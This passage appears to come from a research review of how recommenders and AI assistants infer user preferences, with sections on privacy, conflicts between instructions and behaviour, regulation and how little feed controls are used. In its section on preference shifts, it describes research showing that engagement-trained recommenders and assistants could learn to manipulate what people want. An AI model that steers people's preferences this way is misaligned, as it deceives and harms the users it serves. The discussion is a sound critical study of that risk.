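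In one test, 18 people let the system read their last 200 emails and then judged a sample of its statements. They marked 76 per cent as accurate, including all those with the highest confidence. Simpler versions that couldn't look up older statements were about as accurate, at 73 and 74 per cent, though people preferred the full system's statements in direct comparisons.

The researchers measured how well confidence matched accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower is better, and the full system scored 0.17. But a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.76 × 0.24 ≈ 0.18, so the individual confidence scores added little. In a second test, five people ran the system on their screens for five days. Accuracy was 79 per cent, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.17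 that a constant confidence of 0.79 would have scored. Most of the error came from too little confidence, which is safer than too much.

During those five days, an assistant used the statements to make suggestions. One participant watched people play video games online. The assistant inferred which game characters this person was interested in from where they paused and replayed the streams, then recommended other players who used those characters. The participant later watched some of them. A recommender that did this reliably would find preferences nobody had stated. But participants rated only a quarter of all suggestions as strong or excellent, and all five participants knew the researchers or knew someone who did.

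People didn't always welcome statements they had marked as correct, such as one saying that a participant was unhappy with their job. Another participant said they would hide even true statements about their abilities. People accepted most statements as accurate, but the tests don't show which ones they would want a recommender to use. An inbox also contains messages from other people, and the system took a phishing email as a sign of one participant's personal interest, with fairly high confidence.

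### Profiles for billions of viewers

*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system for a video platform with billions of users. The system removes videos that the viewer has complained about, groups the rest by similarity and gives a small language model a few titles from each group. Grouping makes the output more specific. A model wrote "bengali tv shows" when given one viewer's titles in the order they were watched, but named individual series when the same history was grouped.

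For each group, the model describes the viewer's existing interest and suggests three related interests that would be new to them, as guesses at unstated preferences. The recommender then randomly picks one existing and one new interest, and for each looks for videos that fit both the interest and the viewer's ordinary embedding.

The researchers surveyed thousands of American users, showing each person three videos they remembered watching and the model's label for them. Over 80 per cent said the label summarised the videos very or extremely closely, and 71 per cent were strongly interested in seeing more on the subject. So at least 9 per cent thought the label fit what they had watched but were not strongly interested in seeing more. The main reasons for dissatisfaction with the profiles included missing interests, outdated interests and interests inferred from sporadic activity.

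The survey didn't cover the suggested new interests. A live test of more than 30 days did, but it measured only behaviour. With both kinds of interest in use, watch time rose by 0.04 per cent and the number of active users by 0.03 per cent. Videos found through the new interests were shown 41 per cent less often than those found through existing interests, but viewers were 13.6 per cent more likely to watch them when they appeared. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model uncovered strong interests the old system had missed. But the ranking model may have let through only the most promising unfamiliar videos, which would raise their viewing rate even if most of the suggested interests were poor.

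In *RECAP*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write profiles that predict viewing on Kuaishou, a short-video platform. The model reads up to 500 of a user's recent views in batches of 50, and the profile holds at most eight interests. After each batch, the model lists which interests appeared again and which are new. Ordinary software then updates each interest's strength, removes stale interests and rejects new ones supported by fewer than two videos. The language model made frequent errors when it kept these records itself.

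During training, the model received a higher reward when its profiles distinguished the videos a user watched from those they skipped. The researchers first removed behaviour that seemed inconsistent with the user's interests. They had a second language model predict, from the user's recent history, which of two videos the user would watch, and discarded examples where its predictions tended to be wrong. This removed about 35 per cent of the data for training the system that scored the profiles.

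The results depend heavily on this filter. The measure is again AUC, here the share of pairs from one user's history in which the watched video scores above the skipped one:

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered behaviour | 75.2% | 76.0% |
| All behaviour | 58.7% | 58.9% |

Some of the discarded behaviour was probably noise, such as videos that kept playing while nobody watched. But the first sign of a new interest would also look inconsistent with a user's history, so the filter may remove the evidence needed to discover a preference the user hasn't stated.

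Time in the app rose by 0.139 per cent in a seven-day live test, but the researchers didn't ask users whether their profiles were right. In one example, a model trained without the filter inferred that a user who had watched tarot readings about love was interested in tarot sessions about jealousy and reconciliation. The full system inferred an interest in "Relationship Conflict Resolution Stories", with guidance on healing, independence and self-worth. Zhao and colleagues consider such descriptions of why people watch an improvement. They may help to predict viewing, but this one also implies something about the user's private life that the user never confirmed.

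### Whether the evidence supports an interest

*GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can support the interests they attribute to a user with evidence. A model reads a record of the user's likes, long views and skips, and cites the videos behind each interest. The evidence is sufficient if it includes two deliberate actions (such as likes), three long views, or one deliberate action and two long views. Too many skips or dislikes rule the interest out. Another language model discards irrelevant citations.

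The main test used artificial users, each assembled from the histories of at least ten people with similar interests. Precision is roughly the share of a model's interest categories that had enough evidence. Recall compares these with all the supported categories that any of the models found:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.1% | 60.5% |
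| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.5% |
| Claude 4.6 | 50.0% | 49.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 12.9% |

All 11 models had higher precision than recall, so they missed many interests that the evidence supported. When an interest failed the test, the model had usually cited too few positive events, even though its instructions stated the minimum. Fostiropoulos and colleagues attribute this to poor counting. Kuaishou uses ordinary software to keep the records, which is a sensible remedy. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than the ones tested and may count better anyway.

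The researchers also compared eight models' inferences with the interests 593 users reported in a survey. Qwen3-VL-235B had enough evidence for only 25 per cent of its categories, yet 57 per cent of its predictions matched what people said. It also found 66 per cent of the interests they reported, more than any other model. A model can therefore be right about a person without enough evidence, perhaps because it has learned which interests tend to go together. That could help it guess unstated preferences, but could also lead it to stereotype people.

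The four studies tested different standards:

| | Predicts behaviour | Matches the evidence | Endorsed by the person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shaikh and colleagues | Not tested | Not scored separately | 76–79% of statements judged accurate |
| Wang and colleagues | Watch time up 0.04% | Over 80% said the label fitted | 71% strongly wanted more |
| Zhao and colleagues | Slightly better prediction | Two videos required for a new interest | Not tested |
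| Fostiropoulos and colleagues | Not tested | 21–82% precision | 43–62% of predictions matched self-reports |

### What assistants do with a history

AI agents that use websites on someone's behalf need to infer preferences to handle requests such as "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy". *PersonaTrail* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that turns browsing into two kinds of memory. It keeps records of individual sessions, which help it find a recipe the user opened last Tuesday, and summaries of similar sessions, which describe the user's preferences. The system outperformed earlier memory systems both on requests about past sessions and on requests that depend on preferences.

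However, the 100 users were simulated. The researchers created each preference by having an agent complete five to eight tasks with the same choice, such as a genre or brand. A real person who bought five crime novels for a parent would produce a similar history, and the test cannot penalise a system for wrongly inferring that this person likes crime novels.

*Textual User Taste* (2026) describes a written profile that several production systems share and that users can see and refine in ordinary language. One correction could improve recommendations in several systems, but an uncorrected error could affect all of them.

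ChatGPT builds its memories from conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 memories from regular users who had donated their data. In 96 per cent of cases, they found no sign that the user had asked ChatGPT to remember anything. About 84 per cent of the memories came directly from what people had said, rather than from speculative inference.

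OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT shouldn't store sensitive information unless the user asks it to, but 35 per cent of participants had health information in its memory. That figure is approximate, because a language model identified the sensitive entries and its labels matched those of human reviewers only about 74 per cent of the time. OpenAI has introduced advertisements based on the content of conversations, so stored or inferred facts could also be used to choose which advertisements a user sees.

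### Sensitive inferences

A browsing history can suggest someone's health, sexuality or politics. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) grades how strongly using a particular AI service indicates a personal trait. It treats use of a general medical adviser as a weak sign of illness, and use of a Quran assistant as direct evidence that the user is Muslim. But a student of religion might also use a Quran assistant, and a parent might read about coming out to help their child. A wrong inference could expose someone to prejudice over a trait they don't have, and even a correct one could reveal something they had kept private.

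In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues showed 18 ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. They reacted with more curiosity than distress, though most found at least one inference uncomfortable. They were much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using the inferences than with the assistant's own company using them. People who agree to upload their conversations for a study may be more relaxed about privacy than others.

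Accurate inferences do not necessarily make people uneasy. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) found that when AI made accurate inferences from people's phones, participants gave accuracy as a reason for comfort more often than for discomfort, by 34 to 16 per cent. Those who were uncomfortable with an accurate inference mostly said that the information was sensitive or private, so a more accurate model would do little to reassure them.

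Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal a person's health, sex life, religion or political opinions, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection extends to facts someone could deduce, such as a person's sexual orientation from a partner's name. In 2023 it ruled that data about visits to websites on these subjects can also be protected. The Digital Services Act bans platforms from using such data to target advertisements through profiling, but the ban doesn't cover recommendations. California's privacy law counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information.

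People who agree to better recommendations have not necessarily agreed to every use of their data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on training assistants to predict which memories people want them to use, warns against treating a predicted preference as permission to collect, keep or disclose information. The reader with the sick friend might welcome fewer illness videos and still object to a company keeping a written statement about the illness.

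### Other people in the history

The friend has not agreed to anything, yet the reader's history contains evidence about the friend's health. One participant in the study by Shaikh and colleagues was a little surprised that the system had named some of their friends. One user in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, described the opposite error, in which the AI added the user's academic details to material about somebody else. Researchers have paid little attention to such problems. *Position* (2025), a survey of privacy research on language models, found that only 5.8 per cent of published work dealt with inferring personal attributes from indirect evidence. Such inferences can expose bystanders as well as users.

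The account holder's consent doesn't solve this, because they can't consent for the friend. A system could instead avoid storing statements about other people. It might use the page about test results to lower its estimate of how likely the reader is to be ill, without recording that a friend may be. This would lose some useful context, but choosing items for a feed rarely requires knowing about a friend's diagnosis.

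### Filters, local processing and review

Shaikh and colleagues tried to make their system judge what users would consider private. Before saving an observation, the system uses a language model to assess what kind of information it contains, who it concerns, who would receive it and whether the user would expect it to be shared. It should block a banking password, for example. Participants flagged only seven of 180 statements as privacy violations. In the five-day test, however, the filter wrongly treated a participant's conversations with other people about a sensitive subject as permission to record it.

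Processing a user's history on their own computer limits who receives it. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) describes a browser extension that learns to predict a user's next actions inside the browser, with controls to switch off logging or delete the data. Shaikh and colleagues also recommend keeping their models on the user's own computer, but in their tests the large language models ran on the research team's servers.

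A local model could also help with a feed that runs on a company's servers. It could analyse the reader's history privately, suggest the request "fewer illness videos" and, if the reader approved, send the platform only that sentence. The platform would still learn something about the reader, but much less than it would from two weeks of searches. Running the model locally wouldn't make its inferences more accurate or hide them from other people who use the same computer.

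Letting people review inferences helps with accuracy. Guo and colleagues found that many of the interests people rejected on Instagram had a real basis in what they had watched, so an automatic check against the evidence would have kept them. Reviewing inferences lets people correct such mistakes and decide how long something should count. One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* thought that if an AI companion had to remember a passing mood, "one week is enough".

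But users can review an inference only after the system has made it. Some of the people Monteiro and colleagues studied wanted to correct or remove inferences, while others accepted accurate ones but wanted to restrict who could use them. Deleting an inference may not remove copies that have already reached an advertiser. Some participants in the five-day test also forgot that the system was monitoring their screens until they looked at the list of statements again.

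The system would be safer if it asked permission before inferring anything about sensitive subjects. The reader could forbid inferences about health and still let the system infer a preference for written gardening guides. The system might then take longer to detect that the reader has seen enough about the disease, but the reader could tell it directly.

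## When an instruction and later behaviour conflict

Suppose someone removes "sports betting" from their interest profile and a few weeks later watches a betting video to the end. The instruction and the behaviour now point in opposite directions. Three quite different people could have done this:

- A football fan who is sick of betting tips watches a report on a match-fixing scandal out of passing curiosity.
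- A recovering gambler watches a tipster late at night after a bad day.
- A journalist who once found the subject dull has started covering the gambling industry and now wants to see it.

The fan and the gambler still want betting kept out of their feeds, but the journalist no longer does. The platform can't use one finished video to determine which of them is watching.

### Four rules

The simplest rule is to follow the instruction until the person withdraws it. This suits the fan and the gambler. The journalist has to remember the setting and change it, which takes a minute if the control is easy to find. A feed that never shows betting videos also gives the journalist few ways to reveal the new interest other than searches and follows.

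Alternatively, the instruction could fade. Suppose it takes 0.80 off the score of every betting video, and this penalty halves every 30 days. A video that would otherwise outscore its nearest rival by 0.10 returns after about 90 days, but one that would lead by 0.40 returns after about 30. The most tempting videos therefore return first, which is the worst order for the gambler.

A platform can also treat the instruction as one signal among many. Trattner notes that Facebook combines people's written instructions with its existing signals. The result then depends on the weights. In the earlier example, one choice on a settings page counted as much as ten late-night views. With those weights, the fan's single video changes little. The journalist gets the subject back after eleven views, but unfortunately the gambler does too.

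Finally, the recommender could ask: "You removed sports betting. Do you want to see it again?" The journalist can say yes at once, and the fan can say no. The gambler, however, gets the question just after a lapse, when it amounts to an offer. Asking the next morning would be safer, and letting people opt out of the question when they remove a topic would be safer still. A platform that timed the question to get the most yeses might well ask at the worst moments.

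| Rule | Curious fan | Recovering gambler | Journalist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prevails until withdrawn | Works | Works | Fails until they change the setting |
| Fades with time | Works at first | Works at first, then fails | Works eventually |
| One signal among many | Works after one video | Fails after repeated lapses | Works after enough viewing |
| Prompts a question | Works, with some nuisance | Risky just after a lapse | Works at once |

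No rule suits everyone, but some mistakes do more harm than others. If the recommender wrongly keeps following the instruction, the journalist has to visit the settings page, whereas the gambler could lose their savings if it wrongly drops the instruction. This favours following the instruction when a user has asked to remove something entirely.

### Scope and duration

Some of these conflicts arise because the control didn't let people specify what they meant. Trattner points out that showing a topic less often, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and argues that the choice should be clear wherever people make it. A pause with a stated length should not end early because someone reads one related article. Changing recommendations should not affect which accounts people follow, and people should still be able to find a newspaper's disaster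 coverage by searching for it.

Trattner proposes three requirements:

1. An explicit pause or removal lasts for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it.
2. Users can suspend one inferred interest and keep the rest of their preferences.
3. The platform explains how it will choose recommendations afterwards.

The second requirement is why a general reset is a poor substitute. After Instagram's reset, recommendations start adapting again to whatever the user does next. The reader with the sick friend would lose years of useful history to remove two weeks of unwanted activity, and one anxious evening could start the problem again.

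CLEAR, the system behind Instagram's Your Algorithm, comes close to the first requirement. An explicit edit takes precedence over later inferences until the user changes it. But this rule applies only to the interest profile, and the ordinary recommender still learns from the betting video. That may be one reason suppressed interests can reappear in the feed.

CLEAR also uses behaviour to decide whether to keep searching for videos that match an interest someone has added. The interest stays on record, but after an initial period the system includes it in its regular search for new videos only if it has enough recent views. An older policy stopped searching once the interest reached a fixed age. In a seven-day randomised test, Guo and colleagues found that the new policy raised the share of active interests with a matching video watched for at least three seconds by 8.34 per cent. The new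 policy seems a sensible compromise, because if someone adds "painting" and then ignores every painting video, the system can stop looking for more without deleting the interest.

Dear Algo requests on Threads expire after three days, so users don't have to remember to undo them. But PPC Land observes that anyone with a continuing interest has to keep repeating the request. The gambler would need to post about 120 public requests a year. Meta also did not say in its announcement whether the requests contribute to a long-term profile, so it might keep what it inferred from a request after the request expires.

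### The case for letting preferences adapt

The preference behind an instruction can be as short-lived as the one behind a click. Someone who removes politics from their feed the morning after an election may want it back by summer and have forgotten the setting. If instructions always override later behaviour, a decision made in a bad mood could shape the feed for years. Many of the interests that people rejected in their Instagram profiles had been transient, and some of their dislikes presumably are too.

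Later behaviour can also show what an instruction meant. If someone asks for less football and then watches every women's match they come across, they may have been tired of men's league gossip. A system that adapted could keep recommending women's matches while reducing other football content, whereas one that took "football" literally would reduce the women's matches too.

Trattner accepts that "show less" can keep adapting to behaviour if people know that it works this way. A platform can also keep learning new interests without restoring one the person has rejected. If someone has removed an interest, the platform could use their later behaviour to suggest a narrower wording, such as "men's football", and wait for them to agree. Letting people choose an end date for each instruction would deal with the ones they forget. The gambler could choose "until further notice", and the person tired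 of election news could choose three months.

### When the feed changes what people want

So far, each person's wants have changed for reasons outside the feed, but a recommender can also change what people want, and so what they later ask for. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that a system trained to maximise engagement over a long period has an incentive to cause such changes, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more content that suits them, or people who hold them may engage more. Moving a user towards such a preference can then produce more engagement than serving the one they have, so a system can learn to do this without any engineer intending it.

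Carroll and colleagues propose estimating these shifts before a platform deploys a new recommender. A model learns from past feeds and choices how users' preferences develop. The platform then simulates the new recommender, using the model to simulate users' choices and update the estimate of their preferences at each step. The researchers compare the result with "safe shifts", changes they have some reason to trust. One standard is the user's initial preferences. The other is how preferences would develop if the recommender picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender.

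They tested this on simulated users whose tastes were directions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. The users gradually adopted tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, and they chose more predictably in some parts of the circle than in others. The recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed them into one of the predictable regions. One that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. The researchers then trained a third recommender with a penalty for departing from the safe shifts. They scored the items that users chose by three sets of preferences:

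| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random feed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender looks best when judged by users' preferences at the time, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences users started with. An ordinary engagement measure would show only the first column.

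The penalty prevented most of the drift, but the score for preferences at the time fell by about 30 per cent, which the researchers call a slight loss. The third recommender's good scores in the other two columns are unsurprising, because it was trained on those measures. The researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would benefit the recommender, and they acknowledge that real platforms may differ. The experiment shows that the incentive can exist and that a platform could look for its effects, but not how far any real feed has changed its users.

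If such shifts do occur, prioritising what people say protects them less than it seems to. Someone who became a keen gambler because of months of tipster videos may sincerely ask for more of them.

### Which self should count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which preferences a system should serve when a person's preferences change. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both instructions are explicit, so a rule that explicit instructions come first doesn't settle which one to follow. The assistant may also have helped to change her mind. If its training rewarded her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about her health worked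 better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

In a second example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into someone who does. The first exposure is worth −100 to him as he is now, and each later one is worth +100 to the person he has become, so three exposures total +100. A system that maximises the sum of his satisfaction, as he feels it at each moment, will therefore show him conspiracy theories. Shortening the period over which the system plans would remove this incentive, but the system would then also ignore delayed harms, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait.

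Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which self should count:

| Whose judgment counts | Why it fails |
| --- | --- |
| The person at each moment | Rewards changing people into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Permits any influence that the final self approves of |
| The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences, or serve an old ambition that now makes the person miserable |
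| The person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| The person at each moment, with no influence on their preferences allowed | Often leaves the system unable to do anything useful |
| The person at the next moment only | Still permits clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One "correct" version of the person | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
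| Every possible version, all of whom must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The rules for the betting video face the same difficulties. Letting the removal prevail favours the user's earlier preference, and risks holding the journalist to an old boredom. Counting the removal as one signal among many gives the user's later preferences more and more weight, including any that the feed may have helped to create. Asking the user makes the outcome depend on what they want at that moment.

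These are toy examples, and Carroll and colleagues use them only to show that each answer can fail. They assume the system knows every version of the person's preferences perfectly, so better inference wouldn't remove the problem. They suspect no single definition of the best behaviour exists. But they are somewhat hopeful, because people who haven't solved this problem still manage to help friends whose wishes change.

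A recommender has an easier task than Alice's assistant in one respect, because leaving out betting videos seldom harms anyone. A platform could reduce the risk of locking users into an old instruction by keeping the control for withdrawing it easy to find, and reduce the risk of manipulating them into withdrawing it by never advertising that control in the feed. The gambler might also want to choose in advance that any withdrawal takes effect only after a week, so that the earlier instruction holds for that week but can still be undone.

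### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for influencing them. Where a platform offers several options, users must be able "to select and to modify at any time their preferred option", as quoted in DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA*. Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer an option without profiling. Neither article gives users a general right to remove a topic or reset a feed.

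A Dutch case has tested how long a choice under these articles must last. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram returned users to the profiled feed when they opened a new session or moved around the app. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the court did not accept that moving between sections of an app was "a deliberate choice to undo that selection". The court held that having to choose repeatedly leads to choice fatigue and infringes users' autonomy. The ruling treats a choice of feed as an instruction that prevails until the user withdraws it.

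The court ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice when they changed sections or reopened the app. The penalty for not complying was €100,000 a day up to €5 million, a limit Meta would have reached in 50 days. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, but about 4 per cent of users had to wait until at least mid-March. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026).

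The ruling is provisional. Meta dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the law, but only for that appeal, and said it would contest the finding in separate proceedings. In May, Bits of Freedom reported that Meta had also gone to the Dutch Supreme Court. The order covers only the Netherlands and the choice between whole feeds. The court's reasoning would fit the betting video well, since watching one video, like opening another section, is not a deliberate withdrawal. But the court did not decide whether removing a topic counts as selecting an "option" under Article 27.

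EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, has complained about YouTube under the same articles, arguing that its option without profiling is counter-intuitive and hard to reach. Fabbri notes that by July 2026 the European Commission, the main enforcer for the largest platforms, had not officially interpreted Article 27(3). That month, though, the Commission published preliminary findings that Meta had not adequately assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations.

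The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors (European Commission, 2025) go further for children. They say that platforms should give priority to explicit signals, such as chosen topics and "show me less", and use viewing behaviour only after assessing whether this is in the child's best interests. Children should be able to reset their feeds "completely and permanently", and their feedback should have a "swift, direct and lasting impact". A platform that follows both recommendations has to decide whether a reset also erases earlier requests to remove a subject. It probably shouldn't, because a teenager who wanted a fresh start would then get back the subjects they had rejected. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to assess whether platforms meet their legal duty to protect minors.

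On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which covers manipulative design, addictive features and AI agents that act for consumers. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly, and add nearly twenty obligations. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it still leaves too much to users. Trattner wants the existing rules enforced and wants the act to add protections for people who correct their recommendations.

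Article 17 of China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since 1 March 2022, requires services to offer either an option that doesn't target personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off, which must take effect immediately. Services must also let users select or delete the tags about their personal characteristics that are used for recommendation. This tag control is closer to an editable profile than anything in Articles 27 and 38, but the article sets no minimum time for a deleted tag to stay deleted, so a service could let the gambler delete "sports betting" and then infer it again from the next video.

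## Low use, cost and commercial incentives

A law can require a platform to follow users' instructions, but few people give any. Platforms also earn money from engagement, and using a language model to read posts for a user is expensive.

### How many people use the controls

At the industry workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues, most platforms said that only a few per cent of their users actively used any control other than following. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1 and 10 per cent of users opted out of the algorithmic feed.

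Surveys give higher figures. The British communications regulator Ofcom found in *Fewer than half of social media users find content controls effective* (2024) that 26 per cent of users had tried content controls at least once. The findings are compatible because the workshop counted active users, while Ofcom counted anyone who had ever used a control. If a different 1 per cent of people used one each month, about a quarter would have done so within two years. Some controls also need little use, since the reader with the sick friend has to remove the illness as a topic only once if the removal works.

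Defaults strongly affect how many people use a setting. A Meta document from 2021, quoted in a later court case, compared two ways of letting people hide the number of likes on posts. When people had to choose to hide the counts, 0.72 per cent did. When hiding was the default, 35 per cent left them hidden. This implies that the other 65 per cent turned the counts back on, which suggests that most people will change a setting when they miss something, and that laziness doesn't fully explain the difference. Hiding likes doesn't alter the ranking, though, and a default can't write a person's request for them, but it can set how much weight a request gets and how long it lasts.

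Better placement also helps. Platforms have introduced people to the controls when they join, prompted them to use the controls, and put the controls on every item. One platform raised participation up to tenfold this way. Cunningham and colleagues don't report the starting rate, but a rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent, for example, would still leave 97 per cent of users not taking part.

Low use matters less when a platform can learn from the few people who respond. Negative reactions on Facebook are about 0.5 per cent as common as positive ones. Yet an internal analysis in 2022 found that predicting them, using signals such as a click on the X in a post's corner, improved a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time by 3.3 per cent and cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10 per cent. Such predictions can improve the feeds even of people who never click the X. However, they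 work best for widely shared dislikes, and would probably not detect that a particular user who gives no feedback is tired of football.

### Distrust and uncertainty

Among people who don't use controls, 68 per cent told Ofcom they were happy with what they saw. But 26 per cent said they didn't trust how platforms categorise content, and the same share said they lacked time. Only 10 per cent said they couldn't find the controls.

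People have some grounds for distrust. Among those who had used controls, 38 per cent said their experience improved, 44 per cent noticed no change and 2 per cent said it got worse. The audits of YouTube found that its older buttons often had weak effects, and people have little reason to press a button again if they saw no difference the first time. Low use may therefore be partly due to poor controls, and it then gives companies less reason to improve them.

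Not knowing about the controls explains less of their low use than one might expect. In Cybersmile's *Forced Feed* (2026), a survey of 2,000 people in the UK, 77 per cent knew they could mark videos "not interested" or dislike them. Only 36 per cent felt in control of what they saw, and 65 per cent wanted more control. That last figure is a poor guide to how many people would use more controls, because agreeing with a survey statement takes little effort.

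Many people steer by other means. Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* reports a survey of 2,000 British and American users by the research firm MTM. Some watched videos for longer to signal interest, searched for topics to trigger recommendations, or kept separate accounts for different purposes. In interviews for *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), nine participants changed what they engaged with to train the feed, and four avoided interacting with posts so they would not leave traces. Several complained that content they had dismissed kept coming back.

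Managing every view takes more work than pressing a button, so people who do this aren't avoiding the button out of laziness. They seem to trust the system to respond to their behaviour more than to their instructions. On TikTok that may be a mistake, since "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in most of Kaplan and colleagues' runs.

Others don't know what to ask for. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) argues that controls are designed for people who know which adjustment to make, when users may only sense that something is wrong. An interview could help them, but it takes more effort than using the buttons that most people already ignore.

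### Has plain language raised use?

Participants in the workshop hoped that an AI assistant might overcome low use, because people's wishes vary too much for a fixed set of options. But they also recognised that people who don't press buttons may not write sentences either.

The companies' publications from 2026 don't settle the question. Guo and colleagues report that, for 82.6 per cent of eligible users with an added interest, matching content made up at least 5 per cent of recommendations. They don't report what share of Instagram's users had added one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that only a limited proportion of people volunteer instructions. Their tailored buttons raised clicks on the feedback controls by 3.3 per cent, a small gain on a low base.

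YouTube raised its limit on custom feeds, which suggests that some people wanted more than one but doesn't show how many people have any. According to *Threads Turns ‘Dear Algo’ Meme Into Official Feature* (Small, 2026), Meta's request feature on Threads began as a joke. People were already writing posts to the algorithm before it could respond, so there is clearly some demand for plain-language requests, but it is unclear whether that demand extends beyond people who enjoy posting.

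Instagram is trying to make Your Algorithm harder to overlook. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, describes tests in which people open it by dragging down the home screen or see it between videos. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, warned that "some might not work". If placement matters as much as the workshop's evidence suggests, these tests could increase use more than a better language model would.

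A prominent control can still lack the option people want. Сизов (2026) reports in *Instagram тестує більше способів налаштування функцій користувацького алгоритму* that the most popular comments on Mosseri's announcement asked for posts from the accounts people follow. Bell (2026) notes in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that Your Algorithm can't do this. Instagram has a separate chronological view of followed accounts, but people who choose it give up personal ranking.

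### What engagement ranking is worth to a platform

Platforms have good evidence that people use a ranked feed more than a chronological one. Cunningham and colleagues collected these results:

| Test of a chronological or nearly chronological feed | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Facebook, 10 days (reported in 2018) | 3% less time spent, and still falling |
| Facebook, three months in 2020 | 20% less time spent |
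| Instagram, three months in 2020 | 10% less time spent |
| Twitter, long-term test begun in 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

Several platforms at the workshop also reported that fewer people kept coming back, and said the losses lasted for months or years. A company that lost a fifth of its viewing time would presumably also lose a lot of advertising revenue.

At a press briefing in September 2026, Mosseri went further, saying that engagement on Instagram can fall by as much as 50 per cent without ranking and that satisfaction drops sharply. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that lower engagement is what Australia's proposed opt-out law is meant to achieve. This reply doesn't address satisfaction. If people are also less satisfied, they have lost something by their own account. But the workshop found that ranking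 changes seldom moved measures of overall satisfaction enough to detect, so a sharp drop would be unusual, and it would help to see the figures.

These experiments don't show that steering is bad for business, because they compared ordinary ranking with sorting by date. CTRL-Rec, Shape Your Feed and Your Algorithm all keep the engagement predictions and add something to them. The ordinary rankings in these tests also included many terms besides engagement, some of which measured quality. The losses are a reason to keep personal ranking, but they are little evidence of how much weight a user's request should get.

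Some evidence suggests that a platform can gain by giving up engagement in the short run. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook ran the opposite test by removing some quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. These users saw about 0.4 per cent more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

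Platforms typically run experiments for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a feature. Results from a test that short could have supported rejecting YouTube's change and removing Facebook's protections. A control that lets people cut back on gripping but unwanted videos could also fail such a short test, even if it would have kept them on the service for years.

There is less evidence on surveys. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was associated with long-term retention, though other models were not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence at the time. Bakhshi and colleagues describe a later test by Meta of a question about returning for similar videos, which is encouraging but lasted only 14 days. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items, but the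 Knight-Georgetown Institute describes the use of surveys in recommendation as "far from pervasive". The large companies at the workshop can probably afford to collect and model answers that smaller companies can't.

Even if steering controls improved retention, a company's interests wouldn't fully align with its users', because some people would use the controls to spend less time on the app.

### Liked more, watched less

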